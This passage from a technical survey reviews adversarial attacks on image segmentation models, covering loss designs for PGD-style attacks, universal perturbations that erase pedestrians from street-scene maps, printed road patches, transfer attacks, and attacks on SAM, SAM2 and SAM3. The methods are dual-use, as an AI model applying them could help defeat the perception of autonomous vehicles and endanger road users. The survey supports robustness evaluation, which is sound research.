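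The attacks also transferred poorly between image sizes. Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations on DeepLab v2 at full resolution and ran the network on half-size images, where it kept 96.9% of its clean score. When they computed the perturbations at three sizes at once, it kept only 20.0% on half-size images. Random JPEG compression also weakened the attack, raising DeepLab v2's score from 15.5 to 47.7, but an attack that averaged over the compression, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), lowered it to 19.7.

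A third case involves the loss. Some segmentation networks end with a conditional random field, a step that encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to share a label. A network with this step resisted untargeted attacks better than the same kind of network without it. More smoothing did not give more robustness, although Arnab and colleagues had expected smoothing to explain the difference. The step also raises the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, and a confident prediction has a small cross-entropy gradient. The advantage disappeared when they aimed the attack at the least likely class, which makes the loss large again.

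Gu and colleagues then showed that a short attack can make a model look more robust than it is. They tested a PSPNet that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. On Cityscapes, with a budget of 8/255, it scored 28.79 after 10 steps of PGD and 3.95 after 100. A normally trained PSPNet scored 0.96 after 10 steps, so at this budget even the badly weighted loss defeats an undefended model. Better weights make more difference when the budget is small or the model is harder to attack.

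### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD splits the pixels into those the model currently gets right and those it gets wrong, and weights the two groups differently:

L = (1/N) [ (1 − λ) Σ_correct Lᵢ + λ Σ_wrong Lᵢ ], with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Lᵢ is the cross-entropy of pixel i, t is the current step and T is the number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, λ starts at 0, so only correctly classified pixels count. By step 51, λ is 0.25, which gives correct pixels three times the weight of wrong ones, and at the last step the two weights are almost equal.

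Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) essentially keeps λ at 0 throughout. But once the attack stops targeting a pixel, later changes to the image can make the model classify it correctly again. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem with fixed values above 0, so they let λ rise. As it rises, the bias of cross-entropy soon returns. Of the two pixels with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the misclassified one has the larger gradient again from step 20.

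Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split between right and wrong. With two classes, a pixel at 0.51 gets full weight in SegPGD's first step and a pixel at 0.49 gets none, so a tiny change in a prediction can abruptly change the direction of the attack. CosPGD replaces the split with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities and the correct answer. If s is the list of a pixel's class probabilities and p is the probability of the correct class, the weight is:

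w = p / ‖s‖

With two classes, the pixels at 0.51 and 0.49 now get weights of 0.72 and 0.69, and those at 0.9 and 0.01 get weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If the weights stay fixed while the program computes the gradient, the correct pixel now counts about ten times as much as the wrong one, the reverse of plain cross-entropy. The rule needs no schedule and also works for outputs that are not simply right or wrong, such as estimates of motion between video frames.

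Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3 on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, with a budget of about 8/255 and 100 steps. PGD reduced the mIoU to 6.79, SegPGD to 2.69 and CosPGD to almost 0. In their example images, PGD and SegPGD left some pixels correct because they made the model label most of the picture as a single class that was present in one part of it. CosPGD changed the label of that part as well.

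These gaps are small compared with the variation between laboratories. For plain PGD on the same architecture and dataset, with the same budget and number of steps, Gu and colleagues had measured 2.85 instead of 6.79. CosPGD's advantage in short runs may be more useful. After three steps, SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3, but the order reversed from five steps on. CosPGD already gave the final order after three steps.

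### Bounded and masked losses, and the combined test SEA

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, replaced the loss instead of adding a weight to it. One of their replacements is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When one of them is the correct answer, with all its probability on a single class, the formula simplifies to:

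JS = log 2 + ½ [ p log p − (1 + p) log(1 + p) ]

The loss is 0 when p is 1 and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, so no pixel can dominate the total. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size ½ p(1 − p) log((1 + p)/p), which shrinks to zero as p does. The gradient is 0.034 for the pixel at 0.9 and 0.023 for the one at 0.01, so the correctly classified pixel counts about one and a half times as much. Giving less weight to confident mistakes suits an attack, but it makes the loss a poor choice for training, where the model has to correct those mistakes.

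Masked cross-entropy sets the loss of every misclassified pixel to zero, which is the same as SegPGD with λ fixed at 0, so those pixels can switch back to the correct class. Croce and colleagues still found that, of five single attacks, it reduced pixel accuracy the most in 11 of 18 tests.

Their third loss targets mIoU, which is hard to attack directly because it depends on all the test images together. They use a simple upper bound. For any class, let TP be the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to it, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. Then:

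IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the model classifies correctly. Its average over classes is at least as high as mIoU, so an attack that pushes this average to zero also pushes mIoU to zero. The average is also a sum over pixels, in which each correct pixel counts in proportion to 1/N_y, where N_y is the number of pixels in its class. The balanced masked loss therefore multiplies each correct pixel's cross-entropy by 1/N_y, taking the counts from the training images. If a dataset has 100 times as many road pixels as bicycle pixels, each correct bicycle pixel gets 100 times the weight of a correct road pixel.

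Croce and colleagues also noticed that PGD sometimes got stuck at the intended budget but made progress at a larger one. Their attack therefore runs 90 steps at twice the intended budget and 90 at one and a half times that budget, then clips the result back and runs the last 120 at the intended budget. This worked better than running all 300 steps at the intended budget or using three fresh starts of 100 steps each.

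The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) combines three attacks, each run for 300 steps with a different loss, and keeps the worst result. For pixel accuracy, it chooses the most damaging attack for each image. For mIoU, the choices affect one another, since changing the attack on one image changes the totals for every class in it. SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU across all images. It then goes through the images in random order, switches an image to another attack if that lowers the mIoU, and repeats until nothing improves, usually after 5 to 10 rounds.

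Some models look far less robust under SEA than under earlier attacks. One adversarially trained model, a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, scored 15.8 mIoU on PASCAL VOC under SegPGD at 12/255 and 5.5 under SEA. But all three attacks in SEA need useful gradients, so SEA can still overestimate the robustness of a defence that only hides them. Croce and colleagues left a black-box attack for segmentation for future work.

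### TsallisPGD

Each of these rules fixes in advance how a pixel's weight depends on its probability, apart from SegPGD's gradual shift. TsallisPGD makes that relation adjustable, through a family of losses with one parameter, q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. For any q below 1 it cannot exceed 1/(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to p is:

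dL_q/dp = −p^(−q) = p^(1−q) · (−1/p)

Since −1/p is the derivative of the cross-entropy, changing q amounts to multiplying each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). With respect to the correct class's raw score, the cross-entropy gradient has size 1 − p, so the new one has size:

g(p) = p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

The table applies this to the two pixels from before.

| q | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) | Which pixel counts more |
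|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.1 | 0.99 | Wrong, about 10 times |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | Correct, about 9 times |
| −1 | 0.081 | 0.000099 | Correct, about 800 times |

The gradient is small both for pixels that are hopelessly wrong and for those that are almost certainly right, so it has a peak in between. To find it, take the logarithm of g and set the derivative to zero:

(1 − q)/p − 1/(1 − p) = 0

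(1 − q)(1 − p) = p

p* = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

With q = 0, the attack puts the most weight on pixels with a probability of 0.5. The peak is at 0.75 with q = −2 and falls toward 0 as q approaches 1. Matyasko and colleagues derive the same peak from a lower bound on the size of the gradient over all the class scores.

No value of q worked best everywhere. On the adversarially trained UPerNet at 12/255, cross-entropy left an mIoU of 22.9, while q = −1 and q = −2 both left 10.2. At 4/255 the best value was 0.5, and it beat cross-entropy by only 0.6 points. TsallisPGD therefore raises q from −2 to 1 in equal steps during the attack. It focuses first on pixels that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and ends with plain cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and then used it unchanged in every test.

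### The attacks under equal conditions

Matyasko and colleagues ran every attack for 300 steps with automatic step sizes and Croce and colleagues' shrinking budget, so only the losses differed. The table shows the resulting mIoU for some of their models. The PSPNet was trained normally, while UPerNet and Segmenter were trained adversarially. ADE20K is a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes.

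| Model, dataset and clean mIoU | Budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes (68.6) | 0.25/255 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes (68.6) | 1/255 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC (75.2) | 4/255 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC (75.2) | 8/255 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
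| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC (75.2) | 12/255 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K (28.6) | 8/255 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

With pixel changes of at most 0.25/255, the strongest attacks cut PSPNet's score from 68.6 to about 5. Arnab and colleagues' single-step attack left a score of 58.5 at the same limit. Most of that difference probably comes from the additional steps, because a 300-step attack using plain cross-entropy already lowers the score to 12.9, though the two PSPNets also have different backbones.

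A change of 0.25/255 is less than one brightness level, so rounding the image to ordinary 8-bit values would erase it, as Arnab and colleagues pointed out about their own smallest perturbations. The result measures the model's sensitivity, not what an attacker could do with an ordinary image file. But a change of 1/255, which such a file can store, reduces PSPNet's score to zero.

On the UPerNet, the choice of loss hardly matters at 4/255 but matters a great deal at 12/255. A likely reason is that few pixels are wrong at the smaller budget, so little of the cross-entropy gradient comes from pixels that are already misclassified. TsallisPGD has the best average rank over the study's 21 combinations of model and budget, but average rank doesn't reflect the size of each lead. At 8/255, TsallisPGD beats SegPGD, which is four years older, by 0.1 points.

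Part of the earlier progress in attacks seems to have come from better optimisation. Croce and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 26.4 for CosPGD on this UPerNet at 12/255, more than twice the 12.6 in the table. Their figures for the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses, 15.1 and 10.3, almost match the later figures in the table. The simplest explanation is that in 2023 they used the shrinking budget and automatic step sizes only with their own losses.

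The comparison also omits the balanced masked loss, the loss designed to lower mIoU. In Croce and colleagues' tests, it reduced the UPerNet's mIoU to 38.4 at 8/255 and 6.7 at 12/255, compared with 39.0 and 9.7 under TsallisPGD. SEA, with three times as many steps, reduced it to 34.6 and 5.5. The TsallisPGD scores are therefore upper limits on this model's robustness.

### Results across 76 models

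Most of these studies attack only a few architectures. SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, applies PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD to 76 trained models across four datasets and records the lowest mIoU from the three attacks. The models fail almost completely after 20 steps at 8/255. This is the broadest evidence against natural robustness, and it doesn't depend on one weak architecture or hundreds of attack steps.

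Models in the benchmark differed more under attacks that limit the Euclidean (L2) size of the perturbation. Those that were more accurate on clean images also tended to be more robust to these attacks. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept some of their accuracy under these attacks, but neither withstood the 8/255 attacks.

The better results under L2 attacks depend on the limit chosen, so they don't show that L2 attacks are inherently weaker. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 512-by-512 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 28. An L2 limit well below that allows much less total change, although the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

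## Attacks on segmentation that choose the result or alter only part of the scene

A segmentation map full of wrong labels is easy to notice, so an attacker who wants a car's software to overlook a pedestrian would do better to produce a map that looks normal except for the missing person. An attacker who cannot edit the image file also can alter only a small part of the scene, such as a poster. Both tasks are harder than causing many wrong labels indiscriminately.

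### Universal perturbations with a chosen output

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) computes universal perturbations that make a model output a segmentation map the attacker chooses. The white-box attack targets FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, on Cityscapes street scenes, usually with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

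With a **static target**, the attacker tries to make the model output the same map for every image. A burglar could use this against a fixed surveillance camera by making the model keep outputting its map of the empty shop. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so Metzen and colleagues set a harder test, in which they tried to make the model output the correct map of one street for pictures of other streets.

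A **dynamic target** removes one class and keeps the rest of the map. The program first runs the model on the clean image. Every pixel i outside the set P of pedestrian pixels keeps its predicted label, and every pedestrian pixel takes the label of the nearest pixel outside P:

target(i) = predicted(i) if i is not in P

target(i) = predicted(j), where j is the pixel outside P nearest to i, if i is in P

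A pedestrian's legs might become road and the head might become building, so the gap is filled with plausible background.

Pedestrians cover few pixels, so an evenly weighted loss mostly rewards the attack for preserving the background. Metzen and colleagues therefore gave the two groups separate weights:

L = (1/N) [ ω Σ_pedestrian Lᵢ + (1 − ω) Σ_other Lᵢ ]

Lᵢ is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the target at pixel i. With ω = 0.9999, each pedestrian pixel counts 9,999 times as much as any other pixel. The loss also excludes pixels to which the model already assigns the target label with high confidence. At each step, the program averages the gradient over the training images and clips the pattern to the budget, as in PGD. The table shows the results on unseen images.

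| Budget | Static target: pixels matching the chosen map | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20/255 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The static figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and would partly match the chosen map even without the attack. With the dynamic target, the attack preserves 86% of the other pixels, which still leaves roughly 70,000 wrong in a 1,024 by 512 image. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the map would probably become suspicious.

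That untidiness seems to come from using one pattern for every image, because perturbations that they computed for a single image achieved both goals almost perfectly. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise used nearest-neighbour targets to remove pedestrians or cars from individual images, and found the other classes "completely preserved".

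The attacker also loses control of the output when the model changes. The static pattern computed on FCN-8s lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8 to 8.8, but PSPNet's output had an IoU of only 9.5 with the map the attacker chose. The dynamic pattern still hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels from FCN-8s itself on CamVid, a different street dataset.

### Changing labels at a distance

These patterns cover the whole image, pedestrians included. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, instead left the objects untouched and changed only their surroundings. Their attack uses a mask M of pixels that it may alter and a separate set F of pixels whose labels it should change:

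minimise over δ: Σ_{j in F} L(y*ⱼ, f(x + M ⊙ δ)ⱼ) + Σ_{j not in F} L(yⱼ, f(x + M ⊙ δ)ⱼ)

The first sum pushes each moving object towards the nearest background label, y*. The second keeps every other pixel at the label y that the model gave it on the clean image. M and F do not overlap.

Altering one part of an image can change the labels elsewhere because segmentation models use context. In a purely convolutional network, each label depends only on a limited window of the image, called the receptive field. PSPNet also averages features over large regions, up to the whole image, and feeds the averages back to every location. If an attacker raises a feature by 10 units across 5% of the image, its overall average rises by 0.5, and that shift reaches the unaltered parts of the image. PSANet and DANet instead use attention to connect distant locations, and DRN widens its receptive field by spacing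 out the pixels that each filter reads.

Nakka and Salzmann tested the attack on 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles filled at least 8% of the picture. They then kept the perturbation a minimum distance from every moving object. The success rate is the share of the objects' pixels to which the model assigned the intended background label.

| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
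|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so the three networks at that level may be more vulnerable than they look. The images were 1,024 pixels wide, so 100 pixels is about a tenth of the width.

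Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their results fit an explanation based on context better. DANet is only one point more accurate than FCN, and DRN is less accurate than FCN, yet both are easier to attack from a distance. The backbone does not explain the difference either, since FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet all use a ResNet.

The attack can also search for the most useful places to alter. It divides the background into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels and penalises the size of the perturbation in each block, which pushes the perturbation in most blocks towards zero. It then keeps the blocks with the strongest perturbations and optimises again. Altering 5% of the background this way relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and DANet, and 1% for FCN.

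Nakka and Salzmann also computed a universal patch for the centre of the image, without targeting particular wrong labels. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels but only 11% of PSPNet's, although the paper describes both networks as vulnerable at that size. A patch covering 9% changed 83% of PSPNet's labels. The changes within these patches reached about 30% of the brightness range, so they would be plainly visible.

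The paper suggests that a small sticker on a building could make nearby cars disappear from a network's output, but all its tests were on image files.

### Printed patches on the road

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches in image files, in the CARLA driving simulator and on a real street. They concentrated on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough for driving, and added PSPNet for the image tests. They designed the patches to cause as many errors as possible, without choosing which wrong labels the networks would output.

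For the image files, the researchers used expectation over transformation (EOT) with random positions, sizes and noise. For the simulator, they also designed "scene-specific" patches. CARLA provides the exact positions of the camera and the billboard, so the program could warp the patch to match the camera's view instead of transforming it at random. They then put the finished patch on the virtual billboard and rendered new images.

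The table gives mIoU with a random patch and then with an optimised one. The patch in the image files measured 300 by 600 pixels and covered almost 9% of the picture. The virtual billboards measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres.

| Network | Image files | Simulator, scene 1 | Simulator, scene 2 | Simulator, scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 60 → 38 | 51 → 48 | 64 → 61 | 63 → 59 |
| BiSeNet | 54 → 19 | 44 → 31 | 60 → 58 | 47 → 45 |
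| DDRNet | 65 → 45 | 51 → 46 | 62 → 49 | 65 → 59 |
| PSPNet | 67 → 1 | – | – | – |

Optimising the patch lowered the three fast networks' scores by an average of 26 points in the image files but only about 6 in the simulator. Part of this gap comes from size, since a billboard looks small from far away. When patches covered about 2% of the image files, the average drop was 13 points. PSPNet's sharp drop fits Nakka and Salzmann's explanation, because its pooling spreads a local disturbance across the picture.

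Patches computed without EOT were more effective on image files, where they cut BiSeNet's score to 5, but in the simulator they were hardly better than random patches. A test on image files can therefore favour patches that have little effect on a road.

For the street test, the team computed a patch for ICNet from 1,000 dashboard-camera images of their own city and printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster. Unlike a random poster, it changed the labels over a sizeable area around it, but it did not affect distant parts of the scene. The team had no correct label maps for these images, so they could not calculate mIoU.

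Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, measured the poster's effect in individual frames from such a test. They covered the poster with white pixels in each frame and calculated the share of labels elsewhere in the picture that changed. This share was under 15% in the earlier frames and grew as the car approached.

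Nesti and colleagues (2022) give several reasons for the weak effect in their supplementary material. A distant poster fills little of the image, and real light and shadow alter its colours. The fast networks also seem to confine the damage to the area around the poster. Because of cost, the poster had only one-fourteenth the area of the virtual billboards. The street test therefore can't show whether the effect was weak because the networks are robust or because the poster was small, although the simulator results suggest that size is not the whole explanation.

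Rossolini and colleagues found that two patches often did more damage than one of the same total area. On Cityscapes, splitting the largest patch in two lowered ICNet's score from 43 to 21, not counting the pixels under the patches.

They also tried to erase pedestrians with a pair of universal patches, using the same nearest-neighbour labels as Metzen and colleagues. The IoU for pedestrians fell from 76 to 73 on ICNet, from 85 to 70 on BiSeNet and from 89 to 88 on DDRNet. Turning road into pavement worked far better on DDRNet, where the IoU for road fell from 98 to 12. Pedestrians are harder to hide with one fixed pattern because they can appear almost anywhere, while roads occupy much the same place in every picture.

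*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a printed patch that made a network label a real cylinder as a cube when attached to it. The scene contained only simple shapes, so the result is weak evidence about traffic. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) used patches that resemble manhole covers to attack segmentation and depth estimation in a simulated driving scene. It recommends certified defences, such as those in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022). Neither result establishes whether a larger poster would do more harm on a real street.

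### Transfer between segmentation models

Patches also transfer poorly between networks, which makes an attack harder when the attacker doesn't know which one a car uses. Nesti and colleagues tried each Cityscapes patch on the other three networks. The patch computed on PSPNet cut that network's score to 23, but left ICNet at 65, BiSeNet at 58 and DDRNet at 67, only 2 to 4 points below their scores with a random patch. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that patches barely transferred, and that a patch's effects stayed local in convolutional networks but not in vision transformers.

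Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that attacks transfer between models less easily in segmentation than in classification. A segmentation model can use neighbouring objects to correct a mistake about one of them, as when a rider helps it recognise the bicycle underneath. The perturbation also tends to overfit the surrogate's features, and segmentation models differ widely in how they gather context. In support, Song and colleagues show that different models respond to different parts of the same image, and that their attack works better once they remove the background.

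Context thus seems to protect models here, whereas it made them vulnerable in Nakka and Salzmann's tests. The two findings are compatible because a white-box attacker can compute how to corrupt the context a particular model uses, but a perturbation made for another model may leave much of that context intact.

SegTrans tries to stop the perturbation from relying on the surrogate's view of the whole scene:

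1. The program divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one small random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest.
2. It repeats this to make five masked copies, each with different rectangles.
3. It runs the surrogate on all five copies and adds up their losses:

 L = Σⱼ CE( f((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y )

Here CE is the cross-entropy, f is the surrogate and mⱼ is the mask for copy j. The attack then changes the perturbation δ to raise this sum, within a budget of 8/255, and draws new rectangles for the next step.

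If each rectangle is 32 by 32 pixels, each copy of a 512-by-512 image shows about 6% of the picture. The perturbation has to work on these fragments without the rest of the scene.

Song and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of mIoU points lost, not the share of images or pixels fooled. The table gives this loss on PASCAL VOC for a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, which scored 75.6 on clean images. The surrogates in the SegTrans rows all use ResNet-50. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original.

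| Attack | Surrogate: FCN | Surrogate: PSPNet | Surrogate: DeepLabV1 | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.9 | 39.0 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 51.1 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| EBAD | 49.9 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 37.7 |
| SegTrans | 62.6 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 30.6 |

MI-FGSM carries momentum from one step to the next, and EBAD combines several surrogate models. Across two target models and two datasets, SegTrans beat EBAD by an average of 8.55 points and processed images about twice as fast.

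Some of SegTrans's lead may come from using more of the perturbation budget. Its PSNR is close to 30.1, the value that would result if every pixel value moved by the full 8/255, so it changes nearly all of them by almost the maximum. Its average squared change is about five times that of PGD or EBAD. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because its perturbations are closer in size to those of SegTrans, which still beats it by 8 to 12 points in the table.

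The paper also claims a success rate above 50% across 288 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, but its results go as low as 25 points. These results include cases where the surrogate and the target are the same model.

The surrogate's backbone has a large effect in Song and colleagues' results, although they say that the choice of surrogate matters little. On PASCAL VOC, perturbations from an FCN with ResNet-50 lowered the score of a PSPNet with the same backbone by 69.9 points, from 71.5. Perturbations from another PSPNet, built on the smaller MobileNet, lowered it by only 39.6. For this attack, matching the target's backbone can matter more than matching the rest of its architecture.

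## Attacks on promptable segmentation models

The attacks in the last two sections cause models to assign pixels to the wrong class, but Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) does not predict classes. It takes a prompt, usually a click or a box, and returns a mask that covers the marked object.

SAM has three parts. A large image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and a prompt encoder turns the click or box into features. A small mask decoder then combines both sets of features into one score per pixel. The pixels that score above a threshold, normally zero, form the mask (*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, 2024). The image encoder doesn't receive the prompt, so SAM runs it once per picture and reuses the features for every click.

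The losses in the earlier attacks compare each pixel's prediction with a correct class, but SAM's masks have no class labels. The correct mask also depends on the prompt.

### Removing a single mask

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, attacked the pixel scores directly. Background pixels usually score around −10, so they used PGD to push every score y down to that level:

L = Σᵢ ( max(yᵢ, −10) + 10 )²

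A pixel with a score of 6 adds 256 to this loss, one at −4 adds 36, and one at −15 adds nothing. Without the maximum, the pixel at −15 would add 25, and the attack would needlessly raise its score.

Ten attack steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered mIoU from 1 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 without the maximum. The score starts at 1 because it measures overlap with SAM's own mask for the clean image. With other targets, the attack made SAM output a cow-shaped mask for a picture of a dog. Zhang and colleagues give examples of these targeted masks but no success rate.

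### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

A perturbation computed for one click may fail when the user clicks somewhere else. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed for a single point left an mIoU of 0.42 at other points. Optimising for 100 points at once lowered this to 0.12, and 400 points lowered it to 0.10. One answer to the unknown prompt is therefore to add up the loss over many prompts:

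minimise over δ: Σₖ L( SAM(x + δ, promptₖ) )

Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, leave the prompts out altogether. Their attack pushes the image encoder's features φ as far as possible from their clean values:

maximise over δ: ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²

If the features no longer describe the picture, the decoder has little useful information for segmenting it, whatever the prompt. The table shows SAM's mIoU on 589 objects in the ADE20K dataset, with one click per object. Without an attack, the mIoU was 59.86.

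| Budget | Perturbation computed for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2/255 | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4/255 | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8/255 | 7.33 | 11.24 |

Extra clicks on and around the object generally did not bring the correct mask back.

Adding up losses targets the masks directly, but only for the kinds of prompt that the attacker samples. The encoder attack covers clicks, boxes and phrases together, but a large change in the features does not guarantee a wrong mask. When Croce and Hein drew a box around the whole picture, SAM still recovered part of the background mask. At 8/255, about 10% of the original score remains after the 400-point attack and 12% after the encoder attack. The first figure measures overlap with SAM's own masks and the second measures overlap with the dataset's annotations, so comparing them doesn't show which approach is stronger.

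### One perturbation for any picture and prompt

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, combined many prompts with a universal perturbation, so that the attacker needs to know neither the picture nor the click. For each of 100 training images, the program runs SAM with ten random prompts and merges the masks into one outline of the main content. It then optimises two losses:

- The spatial loss pushes scores inside the outline below zero and scores outside it above zero, which turns the mask inside out.
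- The frequency loss uses a wavelet transform to separate fine texture from coarse shapes. It rewards changes to the texture and penalises changes to the shapes, because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture.

With a budget of 10/255, one perturbation lowered SAM's mIoU for click prompts from 77.21 to 0.14 on SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM. Perturbations carried over less well between very different datasets. One computed on Cityscapes street scenes lowered mIoU on the everyday photographs of COCO from 62.79 to 22.23.

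The attack's strength also depended on the type of prompt. The SA-1B perturbation computed with clicks left a score of about 27 when users drew boxes, while one computed with boxes left scores of 5 for boxes and 11 for clicks. Using more than ten prompts per image weakened the attack, possibly because the merged outline then included too much irrelevant detail.

DarkSAM's comparison with other universal attacks omits Croce and Hein's encoder attack, which had already cut SAM's score by more than 48 points with a universal perturbation. The attacks it does include lower the score by at most about 13 points, which makes DarkSAM's lead look very large.

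Attacking SAM can also help detect edits to a photograph. Song, Luo and Wan (2025), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, perturb a photograph by up to 16/255 so that SAM gives nearly the same score everywhere. If someone later edits part of the photograph, the new pixels lack the perturbation and stand out in SAM's output. On pictures edited with AI tools, this method located the altered areas with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95 to 0.97. A forger who knew about the method could presumably try to perturb the edited area too.

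### SAM2 and the memory of earlier frames

SAM2 extends SAM to video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and SAM2 follows it through the rest. It stores the prompt and a memory bank of features from earlier frames, and uses both to guide each new mask.

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that DarkSAM cut SAM's score by 98.25% on two video datasets but SAM2's by only 22.26%. Altering a single frame in the middle of a video had little effect because SAM2 still used its memory of clean frames to produce the mask. Corrupting the earlier frames also corrupted that memory, which did affect the mask for the current frame.

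The UAP-SAM2 attack adds one universal perturbation to every frame. During optimisation, it divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. It pushes the model to label object pixels as background, and moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame and towards those of unrelated videos. It also makes the features of consecutive frames less alike, so that the memory bank is less useful for segmenting the next frame.

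With perturbations limited to 10/255, the attack reduced the average mIoU of SAM2-T, one of the smaller SAM2 versions, to 37.7 on three video datasets with click prompts. SAM2 averages above 76 on clean data, so the attack cut accuracy by about half. The best of seven other attacks reduced mIoU to 49.0.

SAM2 is probably harder to attack for reasons besides its memory. When DarkSAM attacked single frames from the same datasets, where SAM2 had no earlier frames to use, SAM2 still scored 53 to 64. SAM2's newer architecture and more varied training data may explain part of this resistance, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest.

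### SAM3 and the presence score

SAM3 also accepts a phrase, such as "yellow bus", and outlines every object that matches it. It first has to estimate whether the picture contains any yellow bus at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, give the final score of candidate i as:

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

Here ℓᵢ is the candidate's own raw score, p is the presence score for the phrase in the whole picture, and σ converts each into a probability. Suppose three buses have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the presence probability is 0.98. Their final scores are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.78, all above a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.48, 0.45 and 0.40, and the model drops all three buses from its output, although their outlines may still be correct.

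SAM3 computes one presence score for each phrase, and that score controls the detection of every object matching the phrase. The scores are all computed from the same image features, so a perturbation that corrupts those features can lower the scores for buses, dogs and phrases that the attacker never tried.

Wang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation from 100 images with up to four phrases each. Their attack, UCD, lowers the highest final scores, shrinks or displaces the masks that remain, and pushes the image features away from their clean values. At 8/255, it cut average precision for masks from 59.43 to 18.73 across five datasets. At 4/255, it had little effect, leaving average precision at 56.73.

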